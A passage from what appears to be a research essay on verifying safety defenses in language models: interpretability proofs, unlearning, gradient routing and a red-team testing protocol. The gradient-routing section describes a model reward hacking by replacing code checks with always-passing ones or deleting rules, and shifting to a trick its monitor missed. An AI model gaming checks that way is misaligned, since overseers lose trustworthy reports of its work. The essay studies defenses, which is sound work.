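It still matters, because it rules out an efficient test that works on every model regardless of its origin. An argument that no route remains therefore has to use information about how the model was trained. A developer who trained the model from scratch can supply that information, but one who adds a defense to downloaded weights has to trust whoever trained them.

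### Proofs for small networks

A proof about a network's output covers every route at once, since it doesn't require a list of the ways the network could produce that output. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and had learned to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The 151 models they trained were right 99.92% of the time on average.

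The simplest proof is to run a model on all 16,777,216 possible inputs. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the model works. These models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Gross and colleagues show that if a model is right on certain simplified versions of an input, which contain only its largest number, its last number and at most one other, then it must be right on the full input. That leaves far fewer cases to check. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler descriptions and assume the worst case for whatever those descriptions leave out.

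| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simplified inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use worst cases for parts of the network | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

This approach is attractive for defenses because it assumes the worst case. An ordinary ablation gives a component one particular output, and a backup may not respond to that output. A proof assumes that whatever the description leaves out does as much damage as it can, and this includes any backup that nobody has noticed.

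The same assumption keeps these proofs from working on larger models, because small errors compound. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate the proofs with crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe several layers with one set of features. If a description is off by some amount before a layer, the error after the layer is at most

K × error before the layer + new error

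where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. Suppose K is 3 and every layer adds a new error of 0.1. The bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two and 1.3 after three, and after ten layers it is about 2,950. The real errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can't use that unless someone can explain why they cancel. In small models that write children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers and none for a whole model.

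Even a good bound on accuracy may be too weak for a defense. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves about 790,000 possible inputs unproven, and an attacker needs only one that fails. A proof also requires an exact definition of failure. That is easy to give when the task is to write the largest number, but nobody has a formal definition of harmful text.

Other recent work proves properties of larger models by considering far fewer inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from one prompt and prove that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token under every small change to the embeddings. They tried this on two heads in GPT-2-small that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting repeated names. For the smallest changes, they could certify one head on all 60 prompts but the other on only one prompt. For changes four times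 as large, they could certify neither head. Even those changes were only a few percent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the proof covers no prompt other than the original. Their results for deeper layers also rely on an error they estimated by sampling.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use larger sets, which contain every way of replacing the words of a sentence with synonyms. They bound how much a sparse autoencoder can deviate from the layer it describes, one layer at a time, because current verification software can't handle a full model. Even after they retrained an autoencoder for GPT-2 to be more reliable, only two or three of a sentence's top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20. If someone searches for backups among such features, the ones found on one wording may therefore not be the ones that matter on another. The model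 itself may be part of the cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next token 21% of the time.

Hadad and colleagues go further in one respect by proving that a circuit matches the whole network across a continuous region of inputs, though so far only for image models.

### Capabilities that the model never learned

A model that never learned a capability has no backup pathway for it. The most direct way to prevent the learning is to filter the relevant material out of the training data. But if 100,000 documents describe something dangerous and a filter catches 99% of them, the model still trains on 1,000. It might also work out the missing material from harmless documents, or read it in a prompt.

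Distillation can remove knowledge that imperfect unlearning leaves behind by training a fresh network to imitate the unlearned one. The Korean experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues suggests that starting from random weights matters. Their teacher had never learned Korean, however, whereas a developer's teacher would be a model with suppressed knowledge, and traces of that knowledge could reach the student through the teacher's outputs. The developer also has to pay for training another model.

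Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behavior, but confines it to a part that the developer can delete. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by cheating on its task. They add two sets of neurons to a trained model. When a monitor flags an answer as cheating, training on that answer updates only the set they plan to delete. Training on other answers updates both sets.

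Ward and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve number puzzles and return each solution with the code that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes or by removing a rule from it. The monitor recognized only the first trick. Penalizing flagged answers stopped that trick, but the model learned to remove a rule instead and did so in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, the model used the first trick in up to 38% of its answers during training, and deleting the neurons added for routing reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. A model trained without routing still cheated in about 22% of its answers after the same neurons were deleted.

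The weak point is again the cheating that the monitor misses. It updates the neurons that the developer keeps, so nothing in the method prevents the model from learning to cheat there. This didn't happen in the experiment, but it could with another task or a worse monitor. Routing also doesn't confine what the model learned beforehand, and this model already cheated in 4.7% of its answers when the experiment began. To confine a dangerous capability completely, a developer would have to start routing before the model first learned it.

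### A protocol for today

None of these methods can currently produce a proof for a large model that covers realistic prompts, and most developers can't start over with cleaner data. Developers can still run a series of tests on a model they have already defended. Before starting, they should write down which outputs count as harmful, where the test prompts come from, and how much computing each test may use. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good.

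1. **Plant a backup.** In a copy of the model, build a second component for some harmless ability that takes over when the first is ablated. If the backup search in step 4 can't find it, the search can't say much about harmful output either. Makou and colleagues did something similar when they trained small transformers to follow two rules with different components, and checked that their method could tell the two apart.
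2. **Check that the defense triggers.** Compare the activations of the original and the defended model on every type of harmful prompt in the test. Where they match, the defense isn't acting, and the developer needs better training text before looking for backups.
3. **Test random prompts.** Draw 3,000 from the stated source and grade the answers. The grader's mistakes count too. If it overlooks one harmful answer in ten, a clean record supports a limit of 0.11% instead of 0.1%.
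4. **Search for backups.** A defended model may no longer write harmful answers, so measure how probable it considers the tokens of an existing one. Look for components whose ablation lowers that probability more in the defended model than in the original. Ablate the strongest, then search again, because backups can mask each other. Stop when the next candidates matter no more than random components of the same kind. In a rerouted model, the adapters have changed many components at once, so a candidate is a reason to investigate and not yet a backup.
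5. **Search over inputs.** Have people who didn't build the defense look for prompts that break the defended model itself, within the agreed budget.
6. **Retrain.** Train the defended model on half of the blocked material and test it on the other half, in the way Deeb and Roger did, using the format of the test questions. Give the same training to a model that never learned the material, if one is available, to see how much of any recovery is guessing or new learning.

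If a test fails, the developer should find out whether the defense failed to trigger or a second computation took over, repair the defense, and repeat all the tests. The random prompts must be new, because the 3/n calculation doesn't hold for prompts that influenced the repair.

A developer whose model passes everything could then write:

> "We drew 3,000 prompts at random from our stated source, and none led the defended model to produce output that we graded as harmful. We are therefore 95% confident that the rate of such output on prompts from that source is below 0.1%. Our search for backups found only the one we had planted. Neither our search over inputs nor our retraining brought the behavior back within the budgets we had set."
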